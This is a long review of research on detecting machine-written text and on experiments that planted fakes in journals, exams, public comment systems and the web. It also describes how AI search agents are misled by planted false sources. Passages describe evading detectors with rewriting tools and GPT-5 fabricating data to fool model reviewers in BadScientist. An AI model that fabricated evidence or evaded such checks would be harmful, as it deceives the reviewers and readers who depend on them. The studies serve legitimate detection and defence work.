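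Most detectors give a text a score *s* and label it machine-written if *s* ≥ τ, a threshold that the user or the vendor chooses. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts with *s* ≥ τ, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine texts with *s* < τ. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against honest writers but lets more machine text through.

### The record of free and early detectors

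Detectors got their bad reputation from tests in 2023. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts one in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choices, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine help made the essays look more human. Those detectors looked for predictable sentences, which a limited vocabulary produces. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been three at most, so running an essay through several detectors gave little protection to the writers most at risk.

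Schnell warns that these results may not apply to current tools, but many free detectors are still poor. Park and colleagues ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. The false-positive rate on the same human texts was 0% for one detector, 25% for another and 100% for a third. Professional human editing raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely available detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

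### Commercial detectors on plain text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and on matching texts by four language models. With a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the free detector 95%. Originality.ai's caution also led it to miss 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero objects in *AI Research* that the researchers read the wrong field of its output, and puts its accuracy on the same texts at 99.5%, just above Pangram's. GPTZero is defending its own product, but that mistake is easy to make.

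Epoch AI, a research group, tested June 2026 versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, against newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When a model wrote from a short, plain request, each detector caught at least 99% of the passages.

General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine-written text too. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* faced an accusation that a prize-winning story was machine-written, and people mocked it for just asking Claude whether it was. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, think this check would have been reasonable a few months later. They gave current models one text at a time, with no search tool. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of wholly machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram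 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One author works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The chatbots also explain their verdicts, but the explanations can rest on false cues. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. On texts in which a machine had put a person's ideas into words, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

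Independent researchers have tested Pangram more often than any other detector. In their tests, it has avoided flagging human writing much more consistently than it has identified machine-generated text.

| Test of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | 1–3%, by model |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0% from plain requests; 10% when imitating an author |
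| Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 | 3% of new abstracts; 36% of light rewrites |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–80%, by model |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

That is one false flag in about 17,500 texts, though the versions differ and some of the texts may have been in Pangram's training data.

### Short, edited and disguised text

Short texts give a detector less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre. GPTZero's false alarm rate stayed below 4%, but it missed up to a fifth of the machine-written restaurant reviews.

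Disguising machine text defeats some detectors but not others. When Jabarian and Imas put machine texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero missed about half or more of them, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used another such tool, Undetectable AI, on research abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96%. They did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense. A forger can also evade detectors without a special tool. Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for something new in the same style, and the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the results. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with Pangram and GPTZero each missing about a quarter of it.

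Karr and colleagues conclude that honest authors who edit their prose with a model run a higher risk of punishment than people who deliberately evade detection. They had Gemini rewrite 642 abstracts, half of them from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. But they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the institution forbids. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's false alarm rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship and accepted less confident ones.

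### New models

A detector can also fail when a new language model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a leading American science journal. They trained their own detectors and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on text from the model it was tested on caught nearly all the rewritten abstracts. One trained only on the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85%, but just 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta.

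Running all 23 detectors together caught almost every rewrite but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged under 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract in 5,000 but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. The company replaced that version of Pangram at the end of September.

### How many flagged texts are innocent

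A false-positive rate is the chance that a human text gets flagged. It is easy to mistake this for the chance that a flagged text is human. In veryfineprint, in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance-reading community takes Pangram's rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human. The two numbers differ, and the second depends on how common machine text is. If *m* is the machine-written share of submissions, *a* the false-positive rate and *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine texts it catches), the human share of flagged texts is

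(1 − *m*)·*a* / ((1 − *m*)·*a* + *m*·*s*).

If 5% of 10,000 submissions are machine-written, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 450 of the 500 machine texts and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one flagged text in six is human-written. If only 0.5% are machine-written, the same detector catches 45 and wrongly flags about 100, so more than two-thirds of the flagged texts are human-written.

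With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the second case would produce 45 correct flags and about one false flag. Each flag would still have a 2% chance of being false, 200 times what the reader of romances supposed, but few gatekeepers have evidence that good.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms if they err on different texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two very different detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. They agreed in flagging 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. That is 0.3% of the pages, whereas each detector alone must have flagged roughly 5%. Agreement may not protect writers with a limited vocabulary, though, since all seven detectors in the 2023 test wrongly flagged the same 18 essays.

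### The dispute over detectors

Some researchers and organisers now consider the best detectors good enough for screening. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set the highest false-positive rate it will accept and then choose the detector that misses the least machine-written text. Pangram was the only one that met a limit of 0.5% without losing much sensitivity. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. In 2026 it used Pangram to reject 178 (18.4%) of the submissions to its position paper track. If the audits are right, fewer than one of the rejected papers should be wholly human.

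Others think such decisions are too serious to rest on a detector's score. Patrick Traynor (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Florida, led a study that judged commercial detectors "poorly suited" to high-stakes use, and he objects that "people's careers are on the line". Karr and colleagues would treat a score as weak evidence and weigh it with drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation.

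Sceptics also expect the difference between human and machine text to shrink as models improve, which would limit any detector. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that people and the model would produce a text from any given set. A detector picks out one set of texts to flag, so

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text fell to 0.2, no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch more than 21% of machine texts. So far there is little sign that TV is steadily falling. Detectors catch almost all the text that 2026 models write from plain requests, and Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant link between a model's release date and the share of its text that Pangram missed. TV does fall when a model imitates one author, which is the case that matters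 for a careful forger.

The two sides are partly describing different texts. On long, unedited English prose, a flag from one of the best detectors is strong evidence of machine writing, while a clean result proves little. For polished prose, the meaning of a flag depends on the rules. It is less certain how often these detectors wrongly flag what people write today, because the low error rates come from texts older than ChatGPT, the only ones certain to be human. Of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues left unaltered, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, or their ordinary prose may look more like a chatbot's, and the study's data cannot separate these explanations.

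Commercial interests also complicate the evidence. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, points out that four Pangram employees helped write a widely reported study that used Pangram to estimate how much American news is machine-written. This matters more because detectors don't always agree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed 108 of 500 Pangram-flagged articles as human.

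### Machine-written and untrue

Both sides are arguing about who wrote a text, but a gatekeeper who fears fabrication needs to know whether it is true. Russell and colleagues did not test factual accuracy because their readers seldom relied on it. Loth and colleagues asked separately whether items were genuine, but do not report how often people were right.

Suppose an editor receives 10,000 pitches, half of them machine-written, and 100 of the machine-written ones contain invented sources. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 5,000 pitches, but only 2% of those would be fabricated. The other 4,900 would come from people who had a chatbot write up real reporting. The same detector would pass everything Stephen Glass wrote, and by correctly flagging the article in *Science* by the false Caroline Williams, it would have cast doubt on accurate facts.

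Desai and colleagues come closer to the gatekeeper's concern by asking models to judge who came up with a text's ideas as well as who wrote its prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97% of a sample of 860 documents. Such judgments could distinguish an author who had a chatbot polish a real argument from one who let it supply the argument, but they cannot show whether a reported interview took place.

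## Tests in which researchers submitted fakes on purpose

The readers in those experiments knew that some of the texts came from machines, and their only task was to judge them. Editors, examiners and officials get no such warning and have other things to decide. Researchers have therefore submitted fakes to them in the course of their ordinary work, usually without telling them, and counted how many got through.

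### What planted fakes can measure

A researcher who submits 100 fakes can count how many pass a check and so estimate *q*, the share of fabricated submissions that pass it. Audits of accepted papers and lists of exposed cases can't give *q*, because nobody knows how many fabricated papers were submitted.

The count is more useful when combined with an audit. Let *x* be the share of accepted texts that an audit finds to be fabricated and *h*, as before, the share of honest submissions that pass. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the base rate:

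*f* = *x·h* / (*x·h* + (1 − *x*)·*q*).

Suppose an audit finds that 1% of a journal's papers are fabricated. If the journal accepts half of its honest submissions, and a planted test shows that it accepts a quarter of the fakes, then about 2% of its submissions are fabricated. The audit result alone would also fit a journal that receives half as many fakes and cannot tell them from honest work. The calculation assumes the planted fakes are about as convincing as real forgers' work, and the researcher can only guess whether they are.

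The method also requires deceiving people who have not agreed to it. It takes up their working time, and a fake that circulates outside the test can mislead others. Researchers can limit the harm by getting approval from someone senior in the institution, paying for the extra work, withdrawing the fakes before anyone acts on them, and explaining the test afterwards. Some institutions cannot be tested this way. For example, a lawyer who knowingly cited a false case to see whether an English judge would notice would be in contempt of court.

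### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon ran the best-known test of this kind, described in *Science* as *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* He used a computer program to produce hundreds of versions of one paper about a cancer drug extracted from lichen, changing the names of the molecule, the lichen and the cancer cells. He also invented the authors and their institutions. Each version contained errors that a competent reviewer should have spotted, such as a graph that did not show the effect the text claimed.

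Bohannon sent the paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. Of these, 157 accepted it and 98 rejected it, and the rest had not decided or seemed to be defunct. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. He did not send it to subscription journals, so the test cannot show whether they would have done better. Some of the journals came from a list of publishers suspected of printing anything for a fee.

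### Unedited answers in a real examination

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Reading in England. In the summer of 2023, the researchers planted 63 exam submissions written by GPT-4 among 1,134 real ones in five psychology modules. The university created accounts for 33 invented students. Real students took these exams at home and were not allowed to use AI. The researchers pasted in the model's answers, changing them only to remove reference lists and format the essays.

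Markers flagged four of the 63 fakes (6%) for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. With so few fakes, the markers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. All four were among the 46 sets of short answers. None of the 17 essays raised concern, although the essay system compared every submission with a large database of existing text. Such software looks for copying, so it finds little in sentences that a model has newly written.

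The markers knew about the threat. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department had told them to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited works that did not support the claim. Some had run exam questions through ChatGPT to see what it produced.

On a 100-mark scale, the fakes scored on average a little over five marks higher than the students' work. They did better in four of the five modules, but tended to score lower in the only final-year module. That module received three fakes, too few to show that advanced questions are harder for a model.

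The test could not measure how often markers wrongly suspect honest students, because nobody knows which of the 1,134 students were honest. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that the markers also passed answers that real students had taken from AI. If so, the test partly compared the grades of AI answers with those of other AI answers.

The university's ethics lead classed the project as quality assurance, so the researchers did not need the markers' consent. Senior staff approved it, the university paid for extra marking, and the researchers explained the study to the markers afterwards. The markers were supportive, perhaps because nobody singled out individuals.

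The test used GPT-4, and a current model would probably write better answers. But the university's systems had no AI-text detector, and Epoch AI found that the best detectors caught nearly all the unedited 500-word passages that newer models wrote from plain requests. A detector would be more relevant here than in a newsroom, because the only deception was about who wrote the answers. It would be less reliable on the short answers, which were limited to 200 words each, and on text that a student had reworked.

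### Comments and letters from people who do not exist

In October 2019 Idaho was seeking federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and the federal agency invited public comments online. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments from similar consultations in other states. The model then produced 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

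A program submitted 1,001 fake comments over four days. The website blocked the computer after 897 comments but accepted the other 104 when they came from different internet addresses. The fakes made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. Many contained invented experience, such as that of a social worker with more than 35 years in Idaho.

Weiss then asked 108 people who had passed a qualifying test to tell a sample of the fakes from other people's comments. They were right 49.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the machine comments to be human, compared with 67% of the others. The comments they wrongly took for machine work often had spelling mistakes or leftovers from a campaign group's template, such as "Insert Comment Here". These readers were online workers who spent about 13 seconds on each comment. Officials might have done better, but they would not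 have much more time if they received as many comments as the Federal Communications Commission did in 2017.

Every fake carried a hidden tag. On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments to disregard, and it removed them. Apart from the survey, the exercise would cost less than $100. Weiss recommended puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, and a code sent to each commenter's email address or phone. A code shows that someone controls the address, though a well-funded campaign could obtain thousands of addresses.

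In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University used a program to send 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model from that year, wrote the others. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they describe how the students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new letters based on those examples. The researchers counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a clearly robotic email.

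Legislators answered the machine's letters almost as often as those written by people, about two percentage points less often overall. Reply rates were virtually the same on gun control and health. Machine letters on education got slightly more replies, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for machine letters was about four points lower.

A reply is a weak measure of belief, because an office may politely answer every email without judging any of them, or be too busy to answer at all. The experiment is better evidence that offices treated machine letters much like students' letters than that anyone believed them. Unlike Weiss, Kreps and Kriner could not return the staff time they had used, which was about 540 hours if each email took one minute.

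Some recipients noticed mistakes. One machine letter was signed "Rebecca Johnson" but claimed to be from a single father, and some letters were inconsistent about which side they supported. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to look for letters that lacked details about the district. Current models seldom make such mistakes and can easily add the name of a street, so these tests probably underestimate how much would now pass a reading check. Verifying that a submission came from a real constituent is a separate step, and neither the legislators' inboxes nor the Medicaid website included it.

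### Machine-written papers and machine reviewers

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, simulated peer review without submitting the fakes to any journal or conference. They had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics without doing any experiments, so it invented the data and drew graphs from them. They told it to make weak work look strong using one of five methods, or all five together. The methods included overstating the gains, choosing flattering comparisons and polishing the presentation. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper. These models saw only the paper and could not search the literature or run code.

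To decide what counted as acceptance, the researchers had the three models score 200 real submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, which had accepted 31.7% of its submissions in 2025. They set one pass mark at an average score of 7, so that the panel would accept about the same share. They set a second at 6.67, above which a real submission had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by ICLR. Each average comes from three whole-number scores, so the gap between the two marks equals one point in one reviewer's score.

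Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers reached the higher mark, depending on the method of deception, and between 49% and 82% reached the lower one. The 82% in the study's summary is the highest of the 12 results. Across the six versions of the test, an average of about 47% reached the higher mark and 64% reached the lower one. Both averages are still well above the share of real submissions that the conference accepted.

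The reviewers sometimes raised integrity concerns about a paper and still scored it high enough for acceptance. Depending on the version, o3 raised such concerns about 26 to 51% of the papers and gave passing scores to 26 to 52% of those it had flagged. In three of the six versions, o4-mini passed every paper it had flagged, but it flagged no more than about 8% of the papers in any version, so those results rest on very few cases. Bohannon had seen something similar among people, when editors accepted 16 of the 36 papers that reviewers had criticised on scientific grounds.

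Averaging several reviewers does not solve this. Jiang and colleagues show that, if reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that a panel of *M* reviewers reaches the wrong verdict is at most

exp(−*Mγ*² / (2*σ*² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)*γ*)),

where *γ* is the distance between the paper's expected score and the pass mark, *σ*² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and scores run from *a* to *b*. The bound shrinks quickly as *M* grows. On a scale of 1 to 10 with *σ*² = 1 and *γ* = 1, it falls from 69% with three reviewers to 22% with 12. But "wrong" here means different from the verdict that the same reviewers would give on average if their scores had no random variation. If polished presentation impresses all of them, a larger panel will accept the fake more consistently.

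The researchers then explicitly asked the models to look for fabrication in 50 of the fakes and 50 real submissions. When the models did this as part of an ordinary review, the share of papers with at least one integrity warning rose from 57% to 86%. Acceptances at the higher mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures seem to combine real and fake papers, so it is unclear how many of the extra acceptances were fakes.

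The models were also poor at telling the fake papers from the real ones. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result came from o3, which flagged 82% of the fakes but also 45% of the real papers. If 2% of a conference's submissions were fabricated, fewer than 4% of the papers flagged at those rates would be fakes.

No person reviewed any of these papers, so the study cannot show how often human reviewers would have accepted them. Matching the models' acceptance rate to the conference's does not make them judge as its reviewers did. People might have been less convinced by the fakes, or as easily convinced as many of Bohannon's journals were. The models could only read the papers, and newer models with access to a database or the authors' code could do better. The forger was also at a disadvantage, because it had no information about the reviewers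 and could not revise a rejected paper. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrules the warning, which would give the warning some effect on the decision.

### When results look too good

The markers in Reading had been told to distrust answers that were too good to be true, but the fakes scored better than most students' work and hardly any aroused suspicion. In *BadScientist*, the papers that claimed extraordinary gains were accepted most often. Impressive results gave the reviewers reason both to doubt a paper and to score it highly, and the second usually had more influence.

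The same cue can turn people against honest work. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event at the Cambridge Festival where four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two liars, an actor posing as a climate researcher and a real researcher who had falsified her results, received the fewest votes. The audience most suspected an astrophysicist and a speaker from a non-profit whose radio broadcasts had saved lives, partly because one listener thought the data "too good to be true". The event was entertainment with a single audience, so it is weak evidence about live checks. Still, the astrophysicist had only four minutes, and the audience mistook the brevity of the talk for a lack of understanding, which suggests that a live check needs time for questions.

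### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a darkening of the skin around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

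The team made the fakes easy to expose. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "the lying loser". The university and its city do not exist, the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text states that the whole paper is made up.

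Someone who read only the abstract would have missed most of this. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024), the second preprint, describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, four weeks of exposure and measurements by instrument. Its one clue, for a reader who knows some physics, is that the supposed blue light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

The server posted that preprint two days after receiving it. By April 2024, before the second preprint appeared, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a real and fairly rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Developers take months to train a model, so the chatbots had probably found the blog posts or the first preprint by searching the web. According to Osmanovic Thunström, when someone described sore, pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis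 and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers had examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe darkening spent more time in front of screens. To explain this result, they cited the preprint and called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light.

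The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) identifies three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April, 23 months after posting it.

Osmanovic Thunström's team had consulted doctors and patients about how to avoid harm, and a mild, nonexistent complaint was a fairly safe choice. But the team left the fake in public, where it reached people who had no part in the experiment, whereas Weiss's fakes were removed before officials made a decision. The longer exposure also made the result possible, since a preprint withdrawn after a week would probably never have reached a journal.

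### How one fake supports another

The sentence in *Cureus* would have passed a record check, because the preprint existed at the address given and described a link between the disease and blue light. But the preprint itself was false. Looking up the named university, or reading the preprint to the end, would have exposed it.

After the *Cureus* article appeared, anyone who searched for the disease could find blog posts, two preprints, a peer-reviewed study and answers from several chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström, who invented the disease, told Scientific American that the published citation made chatbots treat it as more real. This is an observation, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect of systems that give weight to journals.

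These sources seemed independent, but all of them relied on the same invention. Suppose a doctor thinks a newly named condition has a 50% chance of existing, and that any one source is four times more likely to mention it if it exists than if it doesn't. Three independent sources would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third only repeated the first, the odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%. The doctor needs to know how many of the sources are independent, which a list of search results does not show.

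Nobody has established how the *Cureus* authors found the preprint. If a chatbot suggested it, the fake went from the preprint to the chatbot, into a journal, and back to chatbots with more authority than before.

Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the journal *Medicine* had published a case report about a man with "Tin Man Syndrome", whose heart was in his abdomen. Its images appeared to come from a 2015 April Fools' article about the same condition. A reviewer who searched for the syndrome would have found an earlier description that seemed to confirm it. The author admitted that the case was fake, and the journal retracted the report along with five other papers that shared authors with it. No paper in the Web of Science index had cited any of the six.

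Victoria Goldiee's published articles had reassured editors in much the same way. Planting a supporting record takes little effort. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes a February 2026 test in which the reporter Thomas Germain planted a false claim about his skill at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated it. A gatekeeper who asks a chatbot whether an expert, a town or a disease exists may therefore receive the forger's own claim as the answer. Before relying on a record, the gatekeeper has to trace the claim to its earliest source and contact the institution behind it at an address found elsewhere. For bixonimania, the gatekeeper would have had to try to contact a university in a city that does not exist.

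## Studies of how fact-checkers work, with and without AI

Professional fact-checkers trace claims to their sources and call strangers to verify them, so studies of their work show what a thorough check involves and how long it takes. Editorial fact-checkers check a publication's own articles before they appear, while political fact-checkers check statements that politicians and social media accounts have already made in public.

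### Who checks what

In October 2017 Deborah Blum, director of the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, asked 25 science editors at a workshop how many regularly worked with fact-checkers. About six raised their hands (CJR, 2018), and Blum commissioned a survey. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) drew on 301 responses from editors, journalists, fact-checkers and journalism teachers, and on 91 interviews. Its figures for publications come from 79 of the 247 approached, and those that take checking seriously were probably more willing to answer. Even so, only 34% used designated fact-checkers. Another 15% gave the work to copy editors, and most of the rest left it to the writer, the editor or both. About two-thirds said they did formal fact-checking, so at some of them the writers or editors must have been checking their own work.

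In what Borel and colleagues call the magazine model, a checker who had no part in the story compares it line by line with the writer's material and may call the people in it again. This should expose an invented interview, but two common rules weaken the check. Publications' guidelines generally ask the writer to supply contact details, so a forger can choose who answers the phone, as Stephen Glass did with his brother. Many publications also forbid checkers to show sources unpublished text, and 19 editors told the researchers they had such a ban. The ban stops sources from rewriting a story, but it also means the checker has to paraphrase. An expert who hears only the gist of an invented quotation may well agree with it, and Sally Augustin did not object even to the exact words of one in Dwell.

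Under the newspaper model, the writer is responsible for the facts. Editors challenge whatever sounds doubtful, which many of them described as a "sniff test" or "gut check". A copy editor may look up spellings and dates but seldom calls anyone. Because editors judge the text by reading it, the check is only as good as their knowledge of the subject. Ars Technica worked this way in 2018, eight years before it published false quotations attributed to the software engineer.

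Some publications check long features fully and short items lightly. This makes sense on a small budget if writers are honest, but it favours forgers who pitch short pieces. Undark also considered whether it had worked with the writer before, a rule that would have protected Claas Relotius.

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in the summer of 2024, who described choosing a claim, searching for evidence, agreeing on a verdict and writing it up. Earlier studies, including *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), which drew on 26 interviews, had found much the same routine elsewhere. Political fact-checking desks choose claims that are spreading or could do harm, so hardly any would check an invented designer in an article about living-room corners.

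Political fact-checkers are strict about evidence. They look for court documents, official statistics or the person who first made the claim, and one avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". When no document settles the question, they call an expert. At one Polish organisation, the whole team must agree before publishing a verdict.

The researchers had to screen the replies to their call for volunteers, which drew more than 200 spurious responses and 31 genuine ones. They identified the spurious responses by dead portfolio links, incoherent answers and forms completed too quickly.

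### Leaving the page

Fact-checkers also have to judge unfamiliar sources. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University do this. The participants thought aloud as they worked on live websites, and the researchers recorded their screens.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, references and a doctor's name, and advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as likely victims. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy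 more reliable. Five historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the group. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. One fact-checker left after eight seconds, searched for the College's name, learned about the split from Wikipedia, and then came back to read the article. He recognised the advice about not singling out groups as a coded reference to gay pupils, among others, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. Seven of the historians never read laterally about the group, and nine students never left the site.

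The other task concerned minimumwage.com, which presented itself as the project of a non-partisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians did so in six minutes, and 40% of the students did so in seven.

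Leaving the page works because whoever runs a site controls everything on it. The College could not control The Boston Globe's coverage of it. Seven historians mentioned the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust it, but a misleading author can add references as easily as an honest one. Searching well also takes skill. One historian typed the name of the minimum-wage site with a space in it and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

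The study included only ten fact-checkers. The researchers also chose sites that hid or played down their backers, so leaving the page was bound to help. The tasks tested whether people could identify an organisation, which is easier than detecting an invented fact. Someone using an invented name may have no history to find.

### When the other pages are generated too

Lateral reading assumes that the other pages come from people independent of the first author, an assumption that has become less safe. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, refers to a count of 2,089 undisclosed AI-generated news websites made by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The invented disease bixonimania also showed how quickly one fake can acquire apparently independent confirmations.

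AI agents that search on a person's behalf can fail even when the truth is available. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes tests of such agents on artificial internets, written by GPT-5, that mixed truthful articles with false ones containing invented figures, study names and quotations. The agents could have found the right answer by comparing pages, as a test with people confirmed. When the agents failed, it was because they did not search further or weigh conflicting pages against each other.

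In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave misleading documents to "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. The agents' rate of adopting the false conclusion depended on how authoritative the source seemed and how it presented the claim. Adding more misleading documents after the first made little difference, so a forger may need only one good fake. When models examined the same material on its own, they consistently recognised it as misleading. A gatekeeper should therefore have a model assess each important source separately rather than trust a finished report. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

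In the minimum-wage task, one fact-checker relied on a New York Times article, which was useful because the reporter had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office there. A checker who finds five pages about an expert should ask which of them rest on a meeting, a registration or a document, and whether those pages are older than the claim. A forger can quickly set up a website, but will find it much harder to add a report to a newspaper's archive from 2014.

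### How well AI checks claims

Six of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. Some found chatbots more useful for sorting through documents they already had. Newsrooms also use narrower tools. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) lists one from the British charity Full Fact that compares claims with official statistics.

Tests have since located the weak point fairly precisely. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict the verdicts of the American site PolitiFact, which has six grades from "True" to "Pants on Fire", on more than 6,000 claims. They scored each grade by

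F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's uses of a grade that were right and *R* is the share of claims with that grade that the model found, then averaged the six scores. Standard models without a search tool scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but Google's models did worse with search than without it. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

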